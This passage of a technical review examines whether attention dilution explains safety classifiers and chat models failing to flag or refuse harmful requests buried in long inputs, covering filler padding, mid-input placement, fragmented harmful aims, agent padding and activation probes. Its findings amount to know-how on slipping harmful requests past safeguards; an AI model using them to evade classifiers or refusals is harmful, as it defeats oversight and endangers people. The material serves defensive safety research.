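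The first passage caused most of the changes in the classifiers' judgments, and going up to ten added few more. She and her colleagues conclude that length is unlikely to be the main cause. Dilution has trouble explaining this result. In a head that scores the request far above the rest, a little added text should draw away almost no attention and a lot should draw away a great deal, so the effect should not jump at the first passage. However, ten passages come to perhaps 2,000 words, the low end of the range in LongGuard. For Llama Guard 4, the most sensitive of the five classifiers, the share of changes that were for the worse also rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten.

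The LongGuard figures allow a rough test, although Chen and colleagues don't make it. Suppose a classifier gives each input a harm score and flags everything above a threshold, and suppose the scores of safe and unsafe inputs form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is

$$d' = z(\text{unsafe recall}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, and the false alarm rate is 100% minus safe recall. If the filler only makes the classifier more reluctant to answer "unsafe", the threshold moves and $d'$ stays the same. We can then work out what unsafe recall should be at the new false alarm rate. Four of the six classifiers gave almost no unreadable outputs, which makes them suitable for this:

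| Classifier | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Expected at 32,768 words if only the threshold moved | Observed at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 39% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 70% | 33.5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 83.0% | 73% | 32.4% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 86% | 50.3% |

A shift toward "safe" accounts for about half of the fall in LlamaGuard3, a third in Qwen3Guard and less in the other two. The rest comes from the classifiers getting worse at telling unsafe inputs from safe ones. These estimates assume bell curves, and a different assumption would change the exact numbers, but the gaps are large. Dilution could produce both effects, since an attention head that gives less weight to the request also gives more to the filler.

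### Longer inputs without filler

Repeating the harmful sample lowered unsafe recall much less than adding filler did. Over 13 settings (leaving out the two loose ones), average unsafe recall fell from 76.0% to 25.1% with filler and from 85.4% to 67.5% with repetition. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shrinking share of harmful text is the main cause and that length has a smaller, separate effect.

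The 33-point difference between the loss with filler (50.9 points) and the loss with repetition (17.9 points) is only a rough estimate of dilution's effect, because repetition changes more than the length. A classifier given the same threat 300 times has 300 chances to detect it, which could hide part of the damage that length does. Dilution would then account for less than 33 points. But hundreds of identical copies are also a very strange input, and may cause errors that ordinary long text wouldn't, in which case dilution would account for more.

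Recall fell even when the input was repeated harmful text, with no harmless text competing for attention. Elsewhere the study reports that repetition caused no drop in recall, which contradicts its own figure. Unreadable outputs and inputs longer than the model's context window are more likely causes than distance, because some copies are always close to the decision token.

Masking the filler is a cleaner control because it removes the competition for attention without adding evidence. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They tested the models on arithmetic, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and programming, but not safety. They put the facts needed for a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 distractor tokens in between.

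Even when the models could attend only to the facts and the question, accuracy at 30,000 masked tokens was lower in all eight combinations of model and task. The drops ranged from 7.9 points for Mistral on programming to 50 points for Llama on programming and on adding three numbers from a list. The models could still access the text. In a related test with ordinary essays as filler, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word at 30,000 tokens, but answered 24.2% fewer of them correctly.

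So models can get worse with length even when dilution in the strict sense is impossible. Du and colleagues attribute the drop to length itself, but the masked inputs, unlike the short ones, also place the facts 30,000 tokens from the question. To rule out distance, they put the facts directly before the question and filled the space in front of them with blanks. Accuracy still fell, by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. But the blanks were visible and could take attention, so neither test removed both distance and competition for attention. Both models encode only relative positions, so if the researchers had masked the blanks as well, the calculation would have been nearly the same as for the short input.

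It is unclear how far this applies to classifiers. Deciding whether a passage is harmful probably takes fewer steps than solving a mathematics problem, and three commercial models lost much less performance than the two open ones in most of the tests with blanks. Still, several safety classifiers are built on Llama 3.1 8B, so distance could explain some of their failures on long inputs.

### From attention to the margin to the verdict

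The six classifiers' attention mass on the harmful span fell only 3.0- to 5.1-fold as the input became 128 times as long. The filler around a 100-word sample grew even more, from 156 to 32,668 words, or about 209-fold.

The mass falls more slowly because the harmful span, the template and any attention sink also count in the softmax denominator. If they weigh as much together as $X$ words of filler, the mass on the span falls by a factor of

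$$\frac{X + 32{,}668}{X + 156}$$

This equals 5.1 when $X$ is about 7,800 and 3.0 when $X$ is about 16,100. Those values are reasonable for a head with a wide score gap or a sizable sink.

Within a single head, filler lowers the weight on every fixed token by the same factor, so attention on the template and the first token should also have fallen by a factor of three to five, but on average it fell only slightly. Both results make sense if most heads have an attention sink so strong that 32,000 words of filler barely affect it, while a minority of heads with weaker sinks supply most of the attention on the harmful span.

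The margins shrank along with the attention. As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the average margin on unsafe samples fell in all six classifiers. In several of them, the margins of many samples fell below zero, which changed the verdict to "safe". When the harmful text was repeated, most margins stayed level or rose slightly.

Chen and colleagues checked whether the three quantities were correlated, using the average attention mass, average margin and unsafe recall for each of the six classifiers at each of the eight lengths, 48 points in all. Attention correlated with the margin at 0.76, the margin with recall at 0.88, and attention with recall at 0.73. But all three fall as the input grows, so they would correlate even if none affected the others. The researchers therefore removed the part of each quantity that the logarithm of length predicts and correlated what was left. The correlations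 fell to 0.65, 0.83 and 0.56, respectively.

These partial correlations are consistent with attention affecting recall only through the margin. In that case, the one between attention and recall should be about the product of the other two, 0.54, and it is 0.56. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the verdict is computed from the same logits that define the margin. The informative result is the partial correlation of 0.65 between attention and the margin.

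This result doesn't prove that lower attention shrinks the margin, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. After controlling for length, much of the remaining variation is between classifiers. A classifier with better training data might both attend more to harmful text and produce larger margins, without the first causing the second. Controlling for the classifier as well would address this, but it would leave the harder problem that filler could change the query at the decision token, and the changed query could lower the attention and the margin separately. Also, eight measurements from one classifier aren't independent, so the reported significance levels (all below 0.0001) are too optimistic.

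### Changing what the classifier attends to

The interventions are better evidence of cause. Chen and colleagues ran them on the same six classifiers, with unsafe samples in inputs of 8,192 to 32,768 words:

| What the researchers changed | Unsafe recall |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.8% |
| Hid everything except the harmful span and the template | 70.2% |
| Showed an equal amount of random filler instead of the span | 24.0% |
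| Multiplied attention on the span by 2 in selected heads | +1.5 points |
| Multiplied it by 4 | +3.8 points |
| Multiplied it by 8 | +6.4 points |
| Did the same in random heads | −0.3 to −0.1 points |

The selected heads are the 5% that most consistently attend more to the harmful span than to other text. The gain rises steadily with the multiplier and does not appear with random heads, which shows that the selected heads' attention to the span affects the verdict.

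The 47.8% baseline is surprisingly high, since the same six classifiers averaged 39.8% at 16,384 words and 28.8% at 32,768 in the main results. Recall at 8,192 words would have to be about 75% to bring the average up to 47.8%, but it had already fallen to 53% at 4,096. The intervention tests probably used different samples or a different method of interpreting the classifiers' verdicts. Comparisons within the table are still fair, but we can't compare these gains with the losses in the main results.

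The 24.0% flag rate is also odd because the classifiers saw no harmful span in that condition. Either some information about the span still reached the classifiers, or they flag many such inputs regardless. If they flag many regardless, genuine detection at baseline was closer to 24 points than to 48, and showing only the span roughly doubled it.

Amplification recovered only 6.4 points, compared with 22.5 from hiding the filler, but not because the multiplier was too small. At 32,768 words, the selected heads gave the span between 3% and 15% of their weight on average. An eightfold multiplier would raise this to between 21% and 58%, a four- to sixfold increase, about the factor by which the whole-model average had fallen.

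Dilution may cause more than 6.4 points of the loss, because the researchers amplified attention only from the decision token and only in 5% of heads. Any tokens in between that pick up the request and pass it on were still reading a diluted version, and the other 95% of heads together supply a large part of the attention on the span.

Hiding the filler also removes its other effects on the verdict, so the 22.5 points may include more than dilution. Restored attention could account for anywhere from about a quarter to nearly all of the recovery. Amplifying attention to the span in every head, and from every later token as well as the decision token, would narrow that range.

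Even with the filler hidden, the classifiers missed 30% of the unsafe samples, compared with 21% at 256 words in the main results. This difference may only reflect the different samples. We would also expect it if masking leaves the span thousands of tokens from the decision token and that distance does some harm, as it may have in Du and colleagues' experiments.

### The weak middle

Detection depended on where the harmful text was, although dilution in the strict sense does not, because the number of competing tokens is the same at every position. For 256-word prompts, average unsafe recall was 6.7 points higher when the harmful text was at either end than when it was at one of the three positions between. At 16,384 words, the difference was 30.9 points. For responses, it grew from 0.1 to 17.9 points. Liu and colleagues described this pattern in other long-input tasks in 2024 and called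 it "lost in the middle".

In responses, classifiers detected harmful text best when it came at the start, whatever the length, and no better at the end than in the middle. Chen and colleagues suggest that a classifier relies on cues at both the start and end of a user's message but mainly on those at the start of a model's reply. For prompts, the advantage of placing harmful text at the end did not hold at the longest length. Recall for that position fell from 55.5% to 31.3% as the input doubled from 16,384 to 32,768 words.

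Causal masking may also explain the pattern. When a sample is at the start, filler can't alter its vectors, and the tokens just after it can relay its content almost undiluted. A sample at the end lacks that protection but is close to the decision token. A sample in the middle has neither advantage. The recall figures are consistent with this explanation but don't test it. Measuring the attention mass separately for each position would be a good start.

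The pattern is not universal. In Ghorbanpour and Fraser's experiment, Llama 3 found harmful sentences most reliably in the first third of a 1,500-token list, less reliably in the middle and least reliably in the last third. However, the model had to list the harmful sentences instead of giving one verdict, and the last third of a list is a broader region than the very end of an input. Classifiers also differ from one another. At 8,192 and 16,384 words, NemotronReasoning-4B, GuardReasoner-8B and YuFeng-XGuard scored 38 to 44 points higher when the harmful text was at the ends than when it was in the middle, while PolyGuard and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard still performed well at all positions.

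### When related filler helps

In LongGuard, average unsafe recall was higher when the filler was on the same topic as the harmful sample than when it was random. The difference was 1.7 to 4.5 points across the eight lengths tested, and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard was the only classifier that was a clear exception. Attention dilution would suggest the opposite result, because related filler should compete harder for attention. Gao and colleagues found that it does in question answering, where related passages got nearly as much attention as the answer.

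Chen and colleagues call this priming, meaning that text on a risky topic keeps the classifier sensitive to risk. Related filler may take more attention from the request than random filler does, but also add something to an attention head's output that points toward "unsafe". The classifier can then reach the right verdict with less attention on the harmful span. If so, safe samples should draw more false alarms in related filler than in random filler, because the filler itself pushes the classifier toward "unsafe".

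She and colleagues got a more mixed result. Relevant passages changed more verdicts on harmful queries than random passages did in three of their five classifiers, and fewer in the other two. Their measure counts changes in both directions, so it can't be compared directly with recall, but the results suggest that the effect of relevance depends on the classifier.

Other kinds of filler also lowered recall. With real chat conversations around the sample, the six classifiers' average recall fell from 68.7% at 256 words to 27.3% at 32,768. With program code it fell from 83.7% to 49.0%, and with Chinese Wikipedia text from 71.7% to 38.7%. These averages are based on only about 50 unsafe samples per length. Even at 256 words, where there is little filler, recall was 15 points higher with code than with conversations, perhaps because a harmful request stands out more among lines of code than among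 other requests.

### Probes, and classifiers that keep working

An activation probe is a small network that reads the internal vectors of the model it monitors. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained several probe designs on the vectors of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Every probe combines the vectors of all tokens into one score, and some use a softmax-weighted average, much as an attention head does. For the long-input tests, the researchers surrounded requests with whole code repositories. Harmless inputs built similarly averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

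| How the probe combines tokens | Training inputs | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms, long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | Short | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Softmax-weighted average | Short | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Softmax-weighted average | Short and long | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring token per head | Short | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |

The probes that average missed nearly all the long attacks, while one that takes the maximum, which doesn't divide a fixed total weight among tokens, missed almost none. All of them read vectors from the same model, so the signal must still have been present at individual tokens, and averaging diluted it. This is a very clear case of dilution, but the averaging takes place in the probe and not in a language model's own attention heads. Taking the maximum also risks false alarms on very long harmless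 inputs, which have many chances to contain one token that looks suspicious. The third row also bears on the dilution claim, because the same softmax works well once the probe has trained on long inputs.

Kramár and colleagues also prompted whole Gemini models to classify the same inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short attacks and 6.1% of long ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16.0% and 13.4%. Only the smallest model, Flash-Lite, did much worse on long attacks, missing 55.4% of them compared with 11.4% of short ones. The long attacks used different requests from the short ones and always appeared at the start, at the end or just before the last repository, so the test largely avoids the middle of the input, where detection is weaker. But two of the three models showed no loss at lengths far beyond anything in LongGuard. Gemini's attention weights aren't public, so we can't tell whether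 those models' heads kept more attention on the request or the models needed less of it.

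## Evidence from models that refuse

A chat model's refusal is harder to study than a classifier's one-word label, because the model writes a whole reply, sometimes after thousands of tokens of reasoning, and may switch between refusing and complying partway through. Researchers can examine the refusal component and the attention weights in open models, but for most of the largest models they can only count refusals.

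### The refusal component as reasoning grows

Zhao, Fu and colleagues measured how the refusal component in Qwen3-14B changes with the amount of harmless reasoning before the model decides whether to refuse. They took a 47,000-token reasoning trace about a harmless problem and cut text from the middle to make versions of 1,000, 3,000, 11,000, 21,000 and 31,000 tokens. They paired the problem with a request that was harmless, openly harmful, or harmful but disguised. They ran each version through the model and recorded the component at every layer.

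Up to about layer 15 of 40, the component stayed near zero for every kind of request. After that, it was clearly present for harmful requests but shrank as the reasoning got longer, most of all in the late layers. Disguised requests followed the same pattern. For harmless requests, length made little difference. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, behaved similarly between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, though its drop was smaller. The researchers didn't have enough GPU memory to test greater lengths.

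The cuts came from the middle, so every version should end with the same text, and the drop can't come from the model being at a different stage of the problem. But the versions differ in coherence as well as length. The 47,000-token version is intact, while the 1,000-token version lacks 98% of the trace and jumps from its opening to its end. A broken trace might make the model attend more to the prompt, which would raise the refusal component in the short versions. Traces that the model finished by itself at different lengths would avoid this problem, although they would end differently.

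Dilution also predicts that harmful and harmless requests should have similar refusal components. As the attention mass on a request shrinks, a head's output approaches what it would be for the reasoning text alone, whatever the request was. The results go in the predicted direction, but any explanation in which the request has less effect on the model predicts the same.

The harmless requests help rule out another explanation, that long inputs shrink every part of the vector equally. Without reasoning, harmless requests have a negative refusal component in the final layers. If the component is also negative with reasoning, uniform shrinkage would have raised it toward zero.

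### Attention over a much shorter range

Zhao, Fu and colleagues measured the ratio of attention on the harmful instruction to attention on the harmless problem, but only between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens of reasoning. Over that range, the ratio fell from 0.190 to 0.158. Most of the decline was in layers 15 to 35, and layers 28 and 30 showed the largest differences.

This ratio doesn't isolate dilution, since the effect of added tokens cancels out of it. The attention measurements also cover a short range that includes only two of the six lengths in the Qwen3 refusal-component experiment, so we don't know what happened to attention over the other 43,000 tokens. If dilution were the only effect, the attention mass on the request could fall by a factor of at most 4 between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, and at most 47 between 1,000 and 47,000. Measuring the mass at all six lengths would show whether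 it falls along with the refusal component.

Even if attention to the request and the refusal component both fall as the prompt gets longer, they could fall for separate reasons. A better test would hold the length fixed and check whether the requests that get less attention also have a lower refusal component. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) makes this point about retrieval, where earlier studies had not compared attention on the evidence with the model's errors trial by trial.

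### Removing the heads whose ratio fell

Zhao, Fu and colleagues selected the 60 heads in layers 15 to 35 whose attention ratio fell most consistently as the reasoning got longer. Removing six of these heads, especially from layers 15 to 23, weakened the refusal component more than removing six random heads did.

Some of the 60 heads may have been selected by chance. Those layers contain 840 heads. If the researchers computed each trend from four lengths, one per thousand tokens, a head whose ratio only fluctuated would decline at every step one time in 24, so 840 such heads would yield about 35 steady declines. The removal result suggests that the selection wasn't all noise, but random heads are a weak comparison because many heads hardly attend to the request. The selected heads may just be ones that do, and removing those would weaken refusal whether or not their attention fades.

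A fairer comparison would use heads that attend to the request just as much in short traces but keep attending to it in long ones. The researchers also measured how the removals affected the refusal component, not whether the model refused.

### Fading attention to instructions

Outside safety research, there is more direct evidence that reasoning draws attention away from what a user asked for. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models with and without step-by-step reasoning on instructions that included constraints, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. On one set of simple constraints, Llama-3 8B scored 75.2% without reasoning and 59.0% with it. Nearly all the other models also did worse with reasoning, several by only a point or two.

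The researchers then marked the tokens in the prompt that state the constraints and measured attention to them while the model wrote its answer. For one layer, with $C$ for the constraint tokens, $\mathcal{A}$ for the answer tokens and $a_{t,j}$ for the weight from answer token $t$ to prompt token $j$, averaged over heads,

$$\beta = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|\,|C|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{A}} \sum_{j \in C} a_{t,j}$$

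Unlike the attention ratio, this measure reflects dilution, because the reasoning tokens compete for attention with a fixed set of constraint tokens. It was usually lower when the model had reasoned first. The drop was larger when reasoning had made the answer worse, particularly in early and middle layers. The published attention plots come from models of only 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

If dilution caused the failures, longer reasoning should do more harm, but its length hardly mattered. Li, Yu and colleagues correlated the number of reasoning tokens with the change in score for 13 models on two sets of instructions. The 26 correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.15, and 14 were positive, meaning that longer reasoning went with slightly better results. This counts against plain dilution, although harder instructions may both prompt longer reasoning and benefit more from it, which could hide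 some damage.

Lower attention to the original constraints may also be harmless if the model has copied them into its reasoning, since the answer can then draw on the copy. In one of the study's examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeated the constraints for an Italian haiku in its reasoning and then wrote a haiku that met all of them. The scorer still recorded a failure because the reasoning contained commas, which the instruction had banned. Similarly, lower attention to a harmful request may not weaken refusal if a reasoning model restates the request before answering, because the restatement is a second harmful span, much closer to the point where the model decides whether to refuse.

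Research on fading attention to instructions goes back at least to *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), a study of system prompts, the standing instructions an operator places at the start of a conversation. Li, Liu and colleagues had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, and checked in each round whether one of them still followed its own. LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted from its instructions within eight rounds and even began to follow the other chatbot's.

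Li, Liu and colleagues tracked the attention mass on the system prompt in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. It fell sharply from one turn to the next but stayed almost level while the model was writing a turn. If attention spread evenly over all earlier tokens, every new token would lower the mass, whoever had written it, so the number of competing tokens can't be the whole explanation. The other speaker's text may have received higher attention scores than the model's own, or each new turn may have changed the attention head's queries. The researchers favor a geometric account, in which a model's own tokens stay within the narrow range of directions set by its prompt, and text from another speaker widens that range. They present the link between fading attention and drift as a hypothesis.

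The flat stretches in the curves seem to conflict with the results on long reasoning, where all the added text is the model's own. If a model's own text hardly competes with its prompt for attention, 46,000 more tokens of it should draw little attention away from the prompt. But the conversations had to fit into LLaMA2-7B's window of 4,096 tokens, so each turn was short, and the published curves come from a single attention head.

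### Padding an agent's input

If added text dilutes attention, models should refuse harmful requests less often as the input gets longer. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) found that refusal rates can rise or fall. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives models harmful or benign tasks to carry out with simulated tools, and padded the input with up to 200,000 tokens. The table gives results for random tokens placed after the task.

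| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grew | Score on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to either 10% or 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the model's limit of 128,000 | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | Stable, but tested only to 10,000 tokens |

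The study reports that Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell at 200,000 tokens, but it is inconsistent about how far. The abstract gives a fall to about 10%, while the results section reports that the rate halved, which would leave about 40%.

Of the four models, only Grok 4 Fast clearly fits dilution, but at 200,000 tokens it could no longer do benign tasks either. This makes sense because an agent needs the same words to recognize that it should refuse a task and to know what the task is, so an agent that can't read the request is unlikely to carry it out.

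Dilution is dangerous only if it weakens refusal at a length where the model can still do the task. This could happen because a model usually decides whether to refuse near the start of its reply, but can attend to the request again at every later token while it works. Grok 4 Fast began to refuse less often after 5,000 tokens of padding, but its performance on benign tasks collapsed only between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. Its score on harmful tasks stayed near the unpadded level until that collapse, so it isn't clear that the drop in refusals led it to complete more harmful tasks.

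Hadeliya and colleagues distinguished immediate refusals from delayed ones, which came after at least one tool call. Longer inputs increased the proportion of delayed refusals, especially in Grok 4 Fast. A delayed refusal shows that the model could still recognize the harm after failing to act on it at the start. This would fit a weakened signal at the first decision, but the refusal could also come from new evidence the agent sees as it works, such as its search results.

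Attention dilution does not explain why GPT-4.1-nano refused harmful requests more often as text was added. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered these refusals, and refusals can also increase with prompt length without a harmful request. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested models on questions with a false premise. Claude Haiku declined to answer 0% of them at 2,000 tokens and 89.6% at 128,000. Sonnet 5 declined 78.8% at 512,000.

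A refusal rate in a padded test may therefore reflect both a weaker response to harm and a growing tendency to decline any request. The rate can rise even while dilution is happening, or fall for reasons unrelated to it. Subtracting the refusal rate on benign tasks at each length would roughly separate the two trends.

GPT-5's steady refusals also don't show whether added text diluted its attention to the request. Its attention may have held up, or it may have fallen but not by enough to stop the model from refusing. Hadeliya and colleagues also couldn't rule out a separate filter run by the company serving the model. Outside researchers can't read attention weights through an API, so they have no internal measurements to compare with these refusal rates. The internal evidence from reasoning models described above comes from open models of 14 and 20 billion parameters.

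The kind and position of the padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano completed the least of the harmful tasks when the padding described other tasks. It completed more with random tokens, more still with articles related to the task, and the most with unrelated fiction. Other tasks resemble the real one most closely, so they should draw the most attention away from it. In retrieval, *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* finds that competing text causes most of the drop in performance as the input gets longer, while neutral text causes none.

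Padding after the task lowered scores on harmful tasks faster than the same padding before it, in both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast. Strict dilution predicts no difference between the two positions. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest the difference comes from the greater distance between the task and its execution. Their comparison comes close to separating the effect of distance from that of competition for attention, but it measures task completion rather than attention or refusals, and its padding is random tokens, which ordinary inputs don't contain.

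### Harmful aims scattered across the input

So far, the harmful request has been a single passage. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, asked what happens when no passage states the harmful aim and the model has to infer it. They took 100 harmful requests and placed each one in the text of old books, either whole or as two to four incomplete fragments, followed by a neutral question. An automated judge rated the responses from 1 to 5. The safety ratio is the percentage that scored below 5, meaning that they didn't fully serve the harmful aim. These are the averages for 15 models:

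| Surrounding text | Whole request | Two fragments | Three fragments | Four fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% | 54% | 52% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 46% | 43% | 40% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 45% | 41% | 40% |

With whole requests placed in 64,000 tokens of text, Gemini 3 Flash's safety score fell to 55%, but every other model scored at least 91%. The safety classifiers in LongGuard missed far more of the harmful text at similar lengths. If the chat models' attention was diluted too, the dilution rarely changed the outcome.

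However, the safety ratio would miss dilution that made a model overlook the request entirely, since summarizing the book instead would count as safe. Fu and colleagues ran a control in which GPT-oss-20b had to find a single harmless request. Its accuracy was 95% with no surrounding text and 75% at 64,000 tokens. Its 99% safety ratio on whole harmful requests at that length may therefore be partly due to failures to find them.

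Averaged over the three kinds of fragmented request, the safety ratio was already down from 100% to 55% with no surrounding text. Adding 64,000 tokens lowered it by another 13 points. More than three quarters of the total drop therefore comes from the model having to infer the request's aim, not from dilution.

Dilution could explain the remaining 13 points. A fragment looks less harmful than a full request, so an attention head that detects harm would probably give it a lower score, and a smaller score gap makes the head more sensitive to added text. With a gap of 2, a 20-token span keeps at least half of the head's attention until there are about 150 distractor tokens. With a gap of 4, the limit is about 1,090. Nearly all of the extra loss came with the first 16,000 tokens. This is also consistent with dilution, because adding those tokens multiplies the number of competing tokens far more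 than going from 16,000 to 64,000 does.

But a second control counts against this explanation. Fu and colleagues divided harmless requests into fragments in the same way and tested whether GPT-oss-20b could work out the aim. With four fragments in 64,000 tokens, it succeeded every time, while its safety ratio on harmful requests divided this way was 40%. GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar contrast. The models could evidently attend to the fragments well enough to combine them. To explain this result, dilution would have to weaken the heads that detect harm but not those that recover the aim, and the experiment measured neither. The fragments' position in the text also made little difference, unlike in LongGuard, where classifiers were weakest in the middle.

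The dilution claim assumes a harmful span whose tokens already encode the harm. When a prompt scatters the aim across fragments, the full aim exists only after the model has combined them, so there may be no earlier position from which attention could retrieve it.

Adding text didn't always lower the safety ratio. Qwen3-Next, with its reasoning mode on, scored 29% on four fragments alone and 64% when they were placed in 64,000 tokens of text. The model may have recognized more of the harmful aims or failed to reconstruct them, since either outcome raises the ratio.

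### When more reasoning helps

Fu and colleagues also varied how much a model reasons before it answers. When the aims were scattered through 64,000 tokens of text, GPT-oss-120b's safety ratio rose from 12% at low reasoning effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high. This seems to be the opposite of the Qwen3-14B result, where more reasoning weakened the refusal component.

The two results are compatible because the reasoning was about different things. In Qwen3-14B, it concerned a harmless problem and only added competing text. In the GPT-oss models, it dealt with the fragments, so the harmful aim could appear in full for the first time, close to the answer. The traces from GPT-oss-20b support this explanation. With 16,000 tokens of surrounding text, the model pieced the aim together without recognizing it as harmful in 72.7% of responses at low reasoning effort, but in only 13.0% at high effort.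 The average trace grew from 311 to 3,884 characters, or roughly 1,000 tokens, which adds little competition to 16,000 tokens of surrounding text.

Safety training had less consistent effects. Fu and colleagues tested two methods developed for reasoning models, SafePATH and STAR-1, on a 7-billion-parameter model. Both raised the safety ratio on whole requests from 72% to 100%. On scattered aims, the average ratio rose from 34.2% to 82.3% with SafePATH and 55.0% with STAR-1. But refusals of harmless prompts also rose, from 1.6% to 41.2% with SafePATH and 36.4% with STAR-1.

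Because extra reasoning helps models refuse, long inputs may also weaken refusal by shortening that reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models reason less when the input contains more unrelated text. In Qwen3.5-27B, a few hundred distracting tokens could shorten the reasoning by 18%, and longer inputs by 50%. In a test on mathematics problems, accuracy fell mainly on those of medium and high difficulty.

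If the same happens with harmful requests, a model could stop refusing because it reasons less about the request, even if its attention heads still attend to it well. The effect would be larger for scattered aims than for whole requests, as it was in Fu and colleagues' tests, because scattered aims take more reasoning to recognize. This link is a guess, but a simple experiment could test it by keeping the amount of reasoning about the request constant while the surrounding text grows.

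## Lost attention compared with a lost representation

A model that misses a harmful request in a long input may have stopped reading the request, or it may no longer have a usable internal representation of it. The refusal component is low in both cases, so measuring it doesn't show which one happened. Suppose a request normally adds 10 units toward refusal at the decision token. If the attention heads that read the request lose 60% of their weight on it, the total falls to 4. If those heads still add all 10 units but another part of the model subtracts 6, the total is also 4.

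### Four places where the signal can fail

There are four stages between a request and a refusal, and attention dilution is usually described as a failure of transport:

1. Encoding: the vectors at the harmful span represent the request as harmful.
2. Transport: attention heads copy this information to the decision token, directly or through tokens in between.
3. State at the decision token: the contributions of all heads and feed-forward blocks add up to a vector that favors refusal.
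4. Read-out: the remaining layers turn that vector into a refusal, or into the word "unsafe".

The table shows what four tests should find if only one stage fails. The probes detect harm or refusal in the model's vectors. Patching copies internal values from a short input the model refuses into the long input it doesn't refuse.

| Stage that fails | Harm probe at the span | Refusal probe at the decision token | Patching from the short input | Amplifying attention to the span |
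|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Weak signal | Weak signal | Restoring the span's vectors brings back the refusal | Little effect |
| Transport | Normal | Weak signal | Restoring the span's vectors does nothing, but restoring the output of the heads that read it works | Brings back the refusal |
| State at the decision token | Normal | Weak signal | Restoring those heads does little, but restoring the components that oppose refusal works | May work by outweighing the opposition |
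| Read-out | Normal | Normal | Only restoring the later layers' output works | Little effect |

No single test is enough to identify the cause. Amplification can succeed when transport fails or when something else outweighs the request, so the recall that Chen and colleagues recovered with it doesn't prove that transport failed. Transport can also fail for reasons other than dilution, such as greater distance or a changed query.

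A probe that detects harm at some position shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. A probe may also miss harm in a long input only because it was trained on short ones, as Kramár and colleagues' softmax-weighted probe was at first.

### Text after the request can't change its encoding

Causal masking rules out an encoding failure in some experiments without any probe. In the first layer, the vector at position $i$ depends only on the token there. If the vectors entering a layer at positions 1 to $i$ depend only on tokens 1 to $i$, so does the vector leaving it at position $i$, because attention at $i$ reads no later position and the feed-forward block reads only position $i$. The same reasoning applies at every layer:

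$$x_i^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(t_1, \dots, t_i)$$

where $t_i$ is the token at position $i$. Text added after the request therefore can't change the request's vectors, or the keys and values that the model computes from them. Software relies on this when it stores keys and values in a cache and reuses them as a conversation continues.

If a model refuses a request but complies when more text follows it, the vectors at the request were the same both times, and they were good enough for a refusal the first time. The failure must be in the transport of information from the request, in the state at the decision token, or in the read-out. The encoding could still be marginal, as it might be for a disguised request, so that a smaller loss of attention would change the outcome.

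There are a few exceptions:

- **Changes to the cache.** Some systems save memory by discarding old keys and values or by storing compressed versions. The model encoded the request correctly, but later tokens read a damaged copy of it or none at all.
- **Position scaling that varies with length.** Some models slow the rotations of rotary encoding to handle long inputs. If the amount of slowing depends on the total length, the request's own tokens attend to one another differently in a long input, so their vectors change. A fixed amount has no such effect. For PolyGuard and YuFeng-XGuard, Chen and colleagues give a single scaling factor of 4.
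- **Truncation.** If an input exceeds the model's limit, software may cut off its beginning, and the request with it.

Text before the request can change how the model encodes the request, and dilution can be the reason. The words of a request depend on one another for their meaning. For example, the model can represent "kill the lights" as harmless only if an attention head connects "lights" to "kill". Long text before the request dilutes that head's attention to the request's other words, just as it does at the decision token, unless the head reads only neighboring words. Lost attention can therefore cause a lost representation, and we can separate the two cleanly only when the added text comes after the request.

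### Two cases where the text came after

In their experiment on reasoning length, Zhao, Fu and colleagues put the same puzzle prompt before every request and reasoning cut to different lengths after it. The puzzle prompt may have affected how Qwen3-14B encoded the request, but equally at every length. The fall in the refusal component as the reasoning grew must therefore have arisen after the model had encoded the request.

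Qwen3-14B's standard limit is 32,768 tokens, so the 47,000-token version needed either position scaling or positions outside the model's normal range. If the researchers switched scaling on only for that version, the scaling itself could account for some of the difference in its request vectors. But the refusal component also fell across the shorter versions, which fit within the limit.

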